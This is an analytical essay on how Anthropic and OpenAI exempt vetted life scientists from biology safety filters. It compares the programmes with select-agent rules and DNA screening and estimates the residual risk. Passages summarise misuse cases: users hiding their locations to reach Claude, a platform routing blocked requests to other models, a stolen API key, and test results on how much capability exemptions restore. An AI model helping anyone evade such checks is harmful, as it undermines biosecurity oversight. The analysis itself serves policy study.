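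How long an approval lasts is also a compromise. Staff leave, projects change direction and laboratories get new equipment, so an approval gradually becomes less reliable evidence about the people using it. Frequent renewals fix that but take up researchers' time, and a late decision can interrupt their work.

### Anthropic's route from manual exemptions to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has exempted some users from its filters since 2025, when it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4. It vetted these users manually. The filters were narrow then, so most biologists probably didn't need an exemption. Once the broad filters arrived in June 2026, biologists who wanted to use the company's best model did need one.

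At the June launch, Anthropic promised selected biology researchers access to Mythos 5, but the US export controls then interrupted that access. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations, with official approval.

In August, Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It did not say how many there were or whether officials helped choose them. The government's role is clearer in the top tier of the cyber programme, where Anthropic works with the government to review each applicant.

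The August announcement was mainly about a separate offer of 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution could register and then add the rest of the group. This offer also required verification, but it only lowered the price and did not exempt scientists from the safeguards. Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models for the time being.

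By early September the exemption scheme had a name, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only. Anthropic opened it to applications on 17 September. Press accounts of the opening describe two kinds of permission:

- A Standard Use grant covers a team, which has to renew it every year.
- A High-risk Use grant covers a single project and removes the life-science filters. The project has to renew it every six months.

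The accounts disagree about whether the High-risk Use grant includes Mythos. This may partly be because they treat the removal of biology filters and access to Mythos as a single benefit. Anthropic could remove the filters from an Opus model without giving the user Mythos, and Mythos has safeguards too. When it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic said it had designed that model's safeguards specifically to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

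Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos through the recently expanded programme. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, also lists vetted life scientists among the people who can use the new model, but it doesn't specify which grant they need. A laboratory would therefore need to ask whether a Standard Use grant is enough, and whether a High-risk Use grant includes Mythos.

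Vetted laboratories pay the same for Mythos 5.2 as the public pays for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic stores their conversations for 30 days by default, but it plans an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the conversations on the customer's own infrastructure and monitor them there automatically. Until that is ready, eligible cyber customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. The product page lists no such interim arrangement for life scientists.

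How much a laboratory gains from an exemption depends on its field. When Anthropic tested both models on a set of scientific tasks for agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene, so an exemption added less than a percentage point on that mix of tasks. But in a 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Anthropic lists no score for Fable 5.2.

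Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6% on the same test. If the difference is also small in real projects, an unfiltered Opus model would give a protein designer most of the benefit. Anthropic could then reserve Mythos for the few groups that need the extra performance, and fewer people would have unfiltered access to its most capable model. But a single benchmark is weak evidence for such a policy, and it comes from the company that sells both models.

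### OpenAI's separate programmes

OpenAI has several routes for researchers, and they differ in which model the researcher gets.

The Life Science Research Special Access Program seems to be the oldest. OpenAI's description of it refers to the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they must request an application from their account representative. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended work. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with making weapons or with other acute risks, and still monitors for abuse.

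Keeping that last block makes sense under the arithmetic above, because an answer about turning a pathogen into a weapon would help an attacker a great deal and very few vaccine researchers need one.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research has an open application form and covers the company's general-purpose models, which it calls mainline models. The form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, includes the contract, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what an institution agrees to. The acceptable purposes are broad and include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, biosafety, regulatory work, supervised teaching, and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means checking a biotechnology company before investing in it. But an approved institution may use the programme only for the activities described in its application.

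OpenAI puts much of the supervision on the customer. The form asks the institution to confirm that it has:

- policies on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and who actively oversees use of the programme.

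The institution must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and about any breach of the terms. If somebody breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the institution must cover the company's costs, including reasonable legal fees. Government bodies are exempt from covering these costs if the law forbids them to promise to do so.

OpenAI accepts far fewer obligations. It can demand more documents, add conditions, or suspend access without a refund, all "in its sole discretion". It can also change the terms by posting a new version on the form's web page, and an institution accepts the new terms by continuing to use the programme. A company that gives strangers fuller answers about pathogens needs to be able to cut them off quickly. It could still promise to give a reason and allow an appeal afterwards, but the terms include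 neither promise.

OpenAI's application form doesn't specify which blocks the company lifts, so applicants can more easily find out what they must do in return for access than what that access will allow.

OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind instead. GPT-Rosalind has a Research tier, a Discovery tier and an academic plan, and OpenAI also runs a related programme called Rosalind Biodefense. As with Anthropic's similar division, scientists have to work out before applying whether they need a stronger model or fewer blocks on an ordinary one.

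### One virology group applies to both

A hypothetical group of eight researchers at a public university is developing a live vaccine against a respiratory virus. They want a model to analyse their growth data and suggest why some weakened strains grow poorly in cell culture. Fable 5.2 keeps routing these questions to Opus 5. The group does not want to work on weapons, but the dual-use rules clearly cover its questions.

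The professor in charge might start with Anthropic's free subscriptions for scientists, because she qualifies as the head of an academic laboratory. Once verified, she can add her group, and she can apply for up to $50,000 in credits for the project. None of this changes the filter, so her questions still go to the weaker model even though Anthropic knows that she runs a virology laboratory.

She therefore also applies to the Life Sciences Verification Program. If the press accounts are right, she has to choose between a Standard Use grant for the whole group and a High-risk Use grant for the vaccine project. The Standard Use grant is less work, because she would renew it twice over a three-year project instead of five times. But the High-risk Use grant reportedly removes the life-science filters, and Anthropic itself uses growing a virus as the example to explain why it blocks dual-use biology.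 She would probably need the High-risk Use grant, and a second project in the same laboratory would then need its own grant.

She also wants Mythos 5.2, so she asks whether her grant would include it. If it does, Anthropic will store the group's conversations for 30 days, and she has to tell the company that co-owns the vaccine strains about this. A long analysis that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million would cost $120, before any discount for rereading stored text.

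A researcher seeking access from OpenAI must choose a programme before applying. She can apply to the Special Access Program only if her university has a service agreement. If it doesn't, she can still use the form for Trusted Access for Biology Research, and OpenAI's standard services agreement then applies.

The scientific part of the form is easy, since vaccine development is on the list of acceptable purposes, but the legal part is harder. Whoever submits the form must have authority to sign for the university and already have all the internal approvals, so the researcher will probably have to send it to the contracts office. That office must check whether state law allows the university to cover OpenAI's costs. Somebody also has to watch for insider threats. Large universities have staff for computer security and for research misconduct, but there may be nobody whose job covers both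 for one virology laboratory.

Suppose OpenAI approves the group. One Friday evening, the professor discovers that a visiting student may have been using a postdoc's login. She has until Saturday evening to report it, even if the student only wanted help with a graph. A year later, the group becomes interested in how the virus passes between species. This is ordinary virology, but the application described vaccine work, so she should tell OpenAI and wait for its approval before using the exemption for the new research.

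Both companies would therefore learn much about the group that no classifier could detect from a prompt, though mostly about the institution, with little about the eight people who will type the questions.

### The programmes compared

The table leaves out GPT-Rosalind, which gives access to a different model. The entries on Anthropic's grants come from press accounts.

| | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research |
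|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Organisations, through a person with authority to sign |
| What the approval covers | A team (Standard Use) or one project (High-risk Use) | An institution and its intended use | The uses described in the application |
| Models | Include Mythos 5.2, but the grant required is unclear | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Mainline models |
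| What the developer lifts | Life-science filters, under a High-risk Use grant | Limits on detail in dual-use answers, but not the block on weapons | Not specified on the form |
| What replaces the filters | For Mythos, monitoring of conversations stored for 30 days by default | Monitoring for abuse, and the usual usage policies | A named overseer, insider controls, and reports within 24 hours |
| How long it lasts | One year or six months, renewable | Not stated | Subject to further checks and to suspension at any time |

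According to press descriptions, Anthropic controls its grants mainly by keeping their scope narrow and having them expire early. OpenAI relies more on continuous duties and on its right to end access at any time. For the virology group, Anthropic's approach means more paperwork on a predictable schedule, while OpenAI may ask for nothing for long periods and then suddenly demand documents.

Neither company publishes how many researchers have applied to its biology programmes, what share it approves, how long decisions take, or how often and why it has revoked exemptions. Anthropic does publish waiting times for its cyber programme, where it aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days. Red Team Access reviews may take a few weeks, and qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait. Similar interim access would help laboratories too, if the developer could find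 a set of biology questions safe enough to allow before the review is complete.

Waiting times matter most for the shortest permissions. If a decision on a six-month permission took three months, the professor would have to apply for the next one halfway through the first. She can't plan for that without knowing how long other groups have waited, and publishing the number of applications and approvals and the median waiting time would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

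## Who is left out, and what earlier vetting rules cost science

The vaccine group in the last example worked at a public university with a contracts office, so it could at least apply. Many scientists have no such institution. When Fable 5 launched, its filter stopped biologists at famous universities and biologists working alone in much the same way. Once a developer exempts the people it has vetted, its filters still stop scientists who can't qualify or don't find applying worth the trouble.

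Suppose, with invented numbers, that applying for an exemption takes 40 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, or $2,000, and that each wrongly blocked request costs $10 in lost time. The exemption pays for itself after 200 avoided blocks. If it lasts six months and renewing it takes as much work, a laboratory must avoid more than one block a day to break even. A laboratory that asks about a toxin once a week would lose less by accepting the blocks.

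Exemptions may also reduce the pressure on developers to improve the public filter, because the most influential laboratories, which also had the most questions blocked, will have stopped complaining.

### Researchers outside the United States, and the June order

OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, includes free seats but is open only to laboratories at US universities, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A university laboratory in Nairobi or Lyon would need an Enterprise or Business agreement instead. The form for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which covers OpenAI's general-purpose models, has no such restriction, although OpenAI's usual limits on supported countries presumably still apply.

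Anthropic's position is less clear. It invites organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 without naming a country, but in the summer it brought back Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It had earlier extended Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Mythos models to secure software, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. It has given no comparable figure for biology.

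The US export-control order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and interrupted access that summer, arose from concern about cybersecurity, not biology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that officials were worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that its own tests had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, also quotes the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

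The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so it applied to a Canadian postdoc in Boston as well as a researcher in Toronto. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The controls lasted less than three weeks. Turner wrote in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide, and HLTH (2026) reported on 3 July that both models were available again.

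The order is over, but it showed laboratories with foreign staff that they can lose a model overnight for reasons unrelated to their work. Vetting could make a future order harder on them in particular. OpenAI's application for its life-sciences model already includes a government ID check. If a developer knew every vetted user's nationality, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, and their American colleagues would have less reason to protest.

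### Individuals, small companies and students

Both companies' biology programmes take applications from organisations. Neither has an equivalent for independent scientists of the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, which Help Net Security reports may admit individual researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software. A plausible reason is that a record of reporting vulnerabilities suggests a security researcher will report the dangerous things they find, whereas a list of publications mainly suggests that a biologist is competent. But a retired virologist with 40 years of published work is surely easier to assess than many start-ups, and neither company lets her apply alone.

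Small companies can apply, but the conditions are easier for large ones to meet. OpenAI asks for a named person responsible for insider threats, who in a two-person company would also be one of the two people to monitor. It lists dividing privileged roles among several people as an example of a suitable control.

Small companies also miss most of the free offers. The terms of Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) exclude for-profit companies, industry research teams and contract research organisations, which do laboratory work for paying clients. Mithril Medicine would have been ineligible. It was a one-person biotechnology company that used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories in developing treatments for two rare kinds of muscular dystrophy, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026). Anthropic bought it in July, a month before the terms took effect.

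Students depend on their supervisors for access. Under Anthropic's free plan, a verified head of laboratory can add students, up to a total of 25 seats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a similar general offer for research faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years. These researchers can invite up to four verified students or collaborators, but students can't apply by themselves, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The publication rule also excludes a postdoc whose first paper is still under review.

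For GPT-Rosalind, too, the head of the laboratory or a designated lead has to apply, and OpenAI warns that one laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone with an email address at the same university. A doctoral student whose supervisor sees no use for language models therefore remains subject to the public filter, even if another laboratory in the building has an exemption.

### Consumer accounts, cloud services and stored data

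Scientists can't get access just by paying for a subscription. A paid ChatGPT plan doesn't include GPT-Rosalind, and a scientist with a personal Claude account has to persuade an employer to apply for the Life Sciences Verification Program.

Laboratories that use models through another company's cloud can also be left out. GPT-Rosalind isn't available through Amazon Bedrock, which many institutions use to buy AI models. Organisations with a separate approval can use it through OpenAI's own API, but the academic plan doesn't include the API. A university group on that plan can use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and agent work, but can't build the model into its own analysis software.

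Data storage is a harder obstacle for hospitals and for companies with confidential compounds. Vetted life scientists apparently have to accept Mythos 5.2's default 30-day storage until the planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. Anthropic said it would release it to enterprise customers in phases, so even some of them may have to wait.

OpenAI says approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't by itself turn on zero data retention, under which the company keeps no copy of a customer's conversations. Its privacy arrangements for large customers don't automatically apply to the academic plan. The University of Oklahoma tells researchers to keep protected health information out of the general academic offer, because the service doesn't comply with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. A clinical microbiologist who wants to compare bacterial samples with patients' records would have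 to remove the identifying details first or buy a more expensive product.

The exclusion over data storage looks the easiest of these to end, because Anthropic has already designed a remedy. Independent scientists are harder to include, because nobody else has vouched for them.

### Who decides, and who might compete

Exemptions let private companies decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Anthropic's terms for its free plan let it determine eligibility "in its sole discretion", and OpenAI reserves the same freedom to suspend biology access. In September, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could, in its view, support biological weapons development, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it wrote the rule, judged the cases and imposed the penalty itself.

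OpenAI gives refused applicants little guidance. It tells people with questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision to follow the instructions in their notice, and to contact customer support if the next step is still unclear. It also says a new submission doesn't guarantee approval. It doesn't mention review by anyone outside the company or by a second person inside it.

The power to grant exemptions is more troubling when the developer does biology itself. Mithril's two programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects. A Reuters story in Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also built a wet lab for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the start-up Coefficient Bio. Life sciences is among its largest investments by staff and resources. A biotechnology company that wants an exemption may therefore have to describe an unpublished project to a company with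 drug projects of its own. Two people familiar with Anthropic's efforts told Reuters that customers may worry about it learning from their programmes, even though it walls off their data.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, replied that the company isn't competing with firms that bring drugs to market. He said it isn't running clinical trials for now, partly because of these concerns, and is concentrating on needs the industry wouldn't address. His reply addresses the concerns of large drug companies better than those of small biotechnology firms, many of which take a drug through early tests and then license or sell it rather than bring it to market themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, infers that Anthropic may do the same. If so, a firm working on a rare muscular dystrophy would be a direct competitor.

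No public evidence suggests that a developer has refused an applicant to protect its own research. But an applicant couldn't easily detect that motive, since a developer can refuse without disclosing it. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by keeping its drug teams out of application reviews and letting an outside panel hear appeals. The panel would also help applicants with complaints unrelated to competition.

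Defenders of the programmes can reply that science has never been open to everyone. Universities hire and supervise researchers, and biosafety committees approve risky experiments, so a developer that relies on their decisions isn't inventing its own definition of a scientist. That is a good defence against the charge of arbitrary power, but relying on institutions makes the exclusion of independent researchers worse, because the developer also shuts out people those institutions don't cover.

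Free plans address the complaint about money. Anthropic says it intends to go well beyond its first 10,000 seats, and OpenAI plans to give 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027. One of the first institutions was the École normale supérieure in Paris, so the offer isn't limited to the United States. But these general plans don't promise fewer biology blocks. Anthropic's free seats, for instance, left biologists and chemists on its Opus models. The GPT-Rosalind academic plan comes closer to solving the problem because it gives laboratories the specialised model as well as free seats, but it is only available in the United States.

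The programmes are also opening to more people. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program no longer requires an invitation, and OpenAI now invites academics, among others, to propose defensive projects for its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Fewer people need an exemption each time the public filter improves. Some of today's exclusions may therefore exist because the programmes are new, but students and independent researchers will still have no route to an exemption unless the companies change who can apply.

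### What the Select Agent rules cost

The AI programmes are only months old, so nobody has measured their effect on research. The United States has a much longer record of vetting scientists who work with dangerous pathogens.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the controls on "select agents", the several dozen pathogens and toxins on a government list of those that could do severe harm. A laboratory must register before it can hold one, and must tell the government which agents it has, who will work with them and where. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The law bars some people, including those with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. Inspectors visit the laboratory, which must keep detailed records and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Registrations and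 personal approvals last at most three years. Laboratories and people who are denied approval or lose it can appeal in writing.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for damage to research by comparing papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002. It tracked how many papers appeared, who wrote them and which organisations worked together. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that isn't a select agent, as a control.

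Much of what critics had feared didn't happen. The yearly number of papers and authors grew, and new authors kept entering the field. Research didn't become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. American and foreign scientists collaborated more on Ebola but less on anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, even though that work had the least need for strict controls.

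The study found that authors left select-agent research faster than before, while the control showed no such change. The effect on cost was larger, with select-agent research becoming roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers published per million dollars of US research funding.

The twofold to fivefold increase is best read as the combined effect of the rules and a boom in biodefence funding, with the rules' share unknown. Funding rose steeply after the anthrax letters, at the same time as the rules came in. Much of the new money would have gone into buildings, equipment and inexperienced teams, which take years to produce papers, and some of the work may never have been published. Papers per dollar would probably have fallen even without the rules. Comparison with the control organism, *Klebsiella*, doesn't isolate the rules' effect, because research on it didn't get the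 same surge of money. Papers are also a crude measure of output, and the two pathogens studied may not represent the whole list.

### Customer checks on synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also vet their customers, and their product resembles an AI answer more than a vial of anthrax does. US government guidance, first issued in 2010 and later revised, asks these suppliers to confirm the customer's identity and affiliation and to compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. If a supplier finds a worrying match, it asks what the DNA is for and may contact the customer's biosafety officer before shipping.

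Most of the evidence on the cost of DNA screening comes from suppliers. In *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity*, a J. Craig Venter Institute report, Carter and Friedman (2015) warned that screening would take up a growing share of suppliers' costs as DNA became cheaper, because trained staff have to examine suspicious matches by hand. The effect on customers is much less clear. Most orders raise no concern, so a typical laboratory probably notices little beyond opening an account. Researchers who work on listed pathogens face more questions and delays, and people without an institution can find it hard to buy at all. There seems to be no study of DNA customers comparable to the one by Dias and colleagues, so the main reason to think the burden is light is that customers have not complained loudly.

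### What carries over to AI models

| | Select agents | Synthetic DNA | Exemptions for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval allows | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Receiving an order | Getting answers that the public filter blocks |
| Who decides | The government | The supplier | The developer |
| When the closer check happens | Before any work starts | When an order raises concern | Usually before the exemption starts |
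| Physical security needed | A great deal | Little | None beyond ordinary computer security |
| If approval is refused | The experiment can't go ahead | The order isn't filled | The scientist can use a weaker model |

The cost figure from the select-agent study is a poor forecast for approved AI users, who don't need the secure rooms, inventories and inspections that a laboratory with anthrax does. A virologist without an exemption can also keep experimenting and ask a weaker model or a colleague. The loss per person should therefore be much smaller than under the select-agent rules.

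However, far more people want to use language models than want to work with anthrax. The select-agent rules cover roughly 10,000 people, about the number of free seats in Anthropic's first batch. If the rules took 100 hours a year from each of them, the total would be a million hours. If 200,000 scientists each lost only ten hours a year to applications and blocks, the total would be two million. The hours and the 200,000 are invented, but they show how scientists could lose more time overall to a small nuisance than to a strict regime that affects few people.

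AI exemptions, like the select-agent rules, impose a fixed amount of paperwork. A form that needs a contracts office and a named security lead takes about as much work for three researchers as for 300, so small groups will be the first to give up. The effect may be worse for AI than the select-agent literature suggests. New authors kept entering anthrax and Ebola research while the government was spending heavily on the field, which gave laboratories a strong reason to accept the paperwork. AI exemptions come with at most some free seats and credits.

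The decline in foreign collaboration on low-risk anthrax work is another warning, although the study can't establish its cause. If universities are unsure of the rules and leave foreign colleagues off an application, those colleagues could lose access even though no rule excludes them.

Developers could time their checks as DNA screening does. They would confirm a scientist's identity and employer once, which is cheap, and ask about a project only when the filter flags a question. A laboratory that asks about a toxin once a week could then answer a few questions about its work instead of spending $2,000 on an application. But someone would have to review the answers quickly, and an AI agent running overnight would still have to stop and wait for a decision.

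## Whether exemptions for vetted researchers reopen the risk

When a developer exempts a virologist, it turns off a filter that it built because it thought some answers were too dangerous to give out. If the vetting is poor, scientists have filled in forms for nothing and the danger is back. The argument against exemptions goes like this:

1. Exempted users get answers that the public filter withholds because they could help somebody make a weapon.
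2. A few exempted users will be malicious, will act under pressure from someone who is, or will have their accounts stolen.
3. Exempted users know more biology than the public and often have laboratories, so they can do more with a dangerous answer.
4. Exemptions therefore bring the risk back among the people best able to cause a catastrophe.

Defenders of exemptions reply that the group is small, that the developer knows who its members are and records what they ask, that members have careers to lose, and that an exemption can be limited to a single project. These points are compatible with exemptions carrying some risk, and the disagreement is about how much.

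### How much an exemption gives back

The clearest measurement comes from cybersecurity. In Anthropic's October test of its access tiers, Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of 50 simulated attacks without an exemption, 4 under Defense Access and 34 (68%) under Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, the condition that represents the top tier, Specialized Access. Red Team Access therefore restored practically all of the unfiltered model's capability, at least for these attacks.

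The jump from 4 to 34 successes is much too large to be luck, but 50 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Even if the attempts were independent, 34 successes would fit a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 79%, and five attempts at the same challenge aren't independent. A score of 67.6% is impossible in 50 pass-or-fail attempts, so Anthropic presumably ran that comparison a different number of times.

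Anthropic told the press that the results make it confident it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders, but the test supports only part of that claim. The filters stopped users without an exemption, but nobody played an approved user with bad intentions, so the test is no evidence that Anthropic would catch one. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* also notes that this was Anthropic's own evaluation, not an independent audit. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security. None of the 50 attempts triggered a block, so the effectiveness of those remaining blocks is unknown.

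Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a similar test for biology. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the new tiers, covers only cybersecurity and omits the results of the tier test. A biological version would be easy to design. Anthropic could give the same tasks to a model with the public filter, with each kind of grant, and with no safeguards. The tasks could be harmless ones in sensitive fields, such as designing a protein that neutralises a snake toxin. Laboratories would learn how useful each grant is, and outsiders would learn how much of the withheld ability it restores.

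Outsiders currently have to infer from the programme rules whether exempted users can get dangerous answers. OpenAI's Special Access Program still blocks answers associated with making weapons, so its users get much less than full access. Anthropic's High-risk Use grant reportedly removes the life-science filters, which sounds closer to Red Team Access. How much dangerous information exempted users can get therefore depends on what the developer chooses to allow.

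### The five biology cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the threat report behind the September headlines about biological weapons, contains the best public evidence on who wants such answers. It describes five biology cases. In each, the users hid their locations to reach Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

| Subject of the work | What the biology filter did |
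|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests, which the users' platform then learned to send to other companies' models |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Let the work through, and Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Mostly let the work through |
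| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let the work through |

Anthropic doesn't mention an exempted user in any of these cases, and none of them involved a Fable or Mythos model. They are evidence about people who get around the rules for the public and don't directly measure how often vetted researchers abuse an exemption.

Anthropic also couldn't establish that the work was illegitimate. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. All five projects had plausible peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers. The suspicious details were mostly about the circumstances of the work. In the first case, a proposal that looked civilian was for work at a military research institute. In the last case, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports, which might be concealment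 or ordinary caution about unpublished results.

News coverage sometimes left out this uncertainty. McPhillips reported in the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that a 30-day search had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity. But Anthropic, which had searched activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, described most of the 35 efforts as ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential.

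Others doubted the whole report. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. WDBO noted that Anthropic planned to go public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over safety. A more specific reason for suspicion is that Anthropic opened its own trusted-user programme to applications a week after concluding that such programmes were "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities.

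The complaint about verification is fair. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names of people, institutions and countries, since identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, but without those details readers can't check the company's judgment. The charge of self-promotion is weaker, because the report includes a good deal that embarrasses Anthropic. The operator in the first case returned within days of being banned, and the filter mostly allowed the toxin work because Anthropic had designed it to stop beginners from making known weapons.

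The cases support Anthropic's view that a filter can't tell a useful toxin project from a dangerous one, and that the developer needs to know who is asking. But some of these users might have passed a check of their employer, publications and stated purpose if they had worked in a country that Anthropic serves. They were skilled people with credible employers, and one application described access to high-containment laboratories.

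A scientist working for a weapons programme might even pass vetting honestly. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in that position could answer every question on an application truthfully, and the developer would not detect the danger unless it also asked who was paying for the work and who would receive the results.

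### Stolen accounts

An attacker who can't pass the vetting can try to use the account of someone who has passed it. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. In one of the criminal hacking cases in the September report, attackers stole one from a company and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Nothing suggests that this key carried an exemption, but a key with an exemption would be worth more to a thief.

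The way developers grant exemptions makes this worse. Fintable's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) reproduces an approval email that Anthropic sent to an applicant to its cyber programme. The approval covers the uses the applicant described, but it applies to an organisation's account, so whoever controls the account has the exemption.

Good login security reduces this risk considerably. Red Team Access requires controlled credentials and phishing-resistant login, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The same conditions would suit an exemption for biology researchers and would cost a virology group little more than the price of a few hardware keys.

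### The anthrax letters

The best-known biological attack that investigators have blamed on a vetted scientist is the mailing of anthrax letters in the United States in September and October 2001. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory for many years. He died by suicide that July, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

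As part of the case, the FBI matched rare genetic variants in the spores to a flask in Ivins's charge. A National Academies committee reviewed this science in 2011 and found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but judged the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not review the rest of the investigation, such as the records of Ivins's working hours, so its report did not clear him.

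If the FBI was right, the letters are an example of what critics of exemptions fear, because Ivins had permission, expertise and the material. The case also weakens the reply that exempted users are known and their actions logged. The laboratory knew who he was, and its electronic records showed that he spent unusually long evenings in the secure area shortly before the mailings. Those records helped investigators years later but didn't prevent the attack. More than 100 people could have had access to the flask's contents, and the FBI spent years pursuing a former army scientist whom it eventually cleared.

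There may also have been warning signs. After Ivins's death, a panel of mostly psychiatrists reviewed his medical records and found enough to disqualify him from such work. But the panel had the benefit of hindsight, and an AI company doesn't have access to its users' medical records and shouldn't want it.

A single disputed case isn't enough to estimate how often approved people carry out attacks, but a rough estimate is possible from the period under the stricter select-agent rules that followed the letters. The FBI has checked people under those rules since 2003, and roughly 10,000 hold approval at a time, which adds up to more than 200,000 person-years. No biological attack by an approved person is publicly known from that period. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would have produced about 20 attacks. With none known, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 70,000 a year.

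This is fairly reassuring about attacks by approved scientists, but less so about thefts or plans that nobody discovered. Approved scientists under these rules also work behind locked doors and face inspections, whereas someone on another continent can take over an AI account.

### An estimate of the residual risk

The worry about exemptions becomes easier to examine when its parts are separate. For any group of users, the expected harm each year is

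R = N × p × m × H

- N is the number of users in the group.
- p is the yearly chance that a given user is malicious or compromised, which includes coercion and stolen accounts.
- m is the chance that the developer's controls miss the misuse.
- H is the average harm from a case that they miss, allowing for the fact that most attempts at a weapon would fail.

The table applies this to exempted users, for whom the control is monitoring, and to the public, for whom it is the filter. All the numbers are invented.

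| | Exempted users | Public users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users (N) | 20,000 | 100 million |
| Yearly chance that one is malicious or compromised (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Malicious or compromised users a year | 2 | 100 |
| Share missed (m) | 20% | 5% |
| Undetected cases a year | 0.4 | 5 |

In this example, an exempted user is 100 times as likely as a member of the public to be a problem, and monitoring misses four times the share of problems that the filter does. The public still produces more undetected cases, 5 compared with 0.4, because it is 5,000 times as large. The exempted group is therefore the larger danger only if each of its undetected cases is more than 12.5 times as harmful as one from the public.

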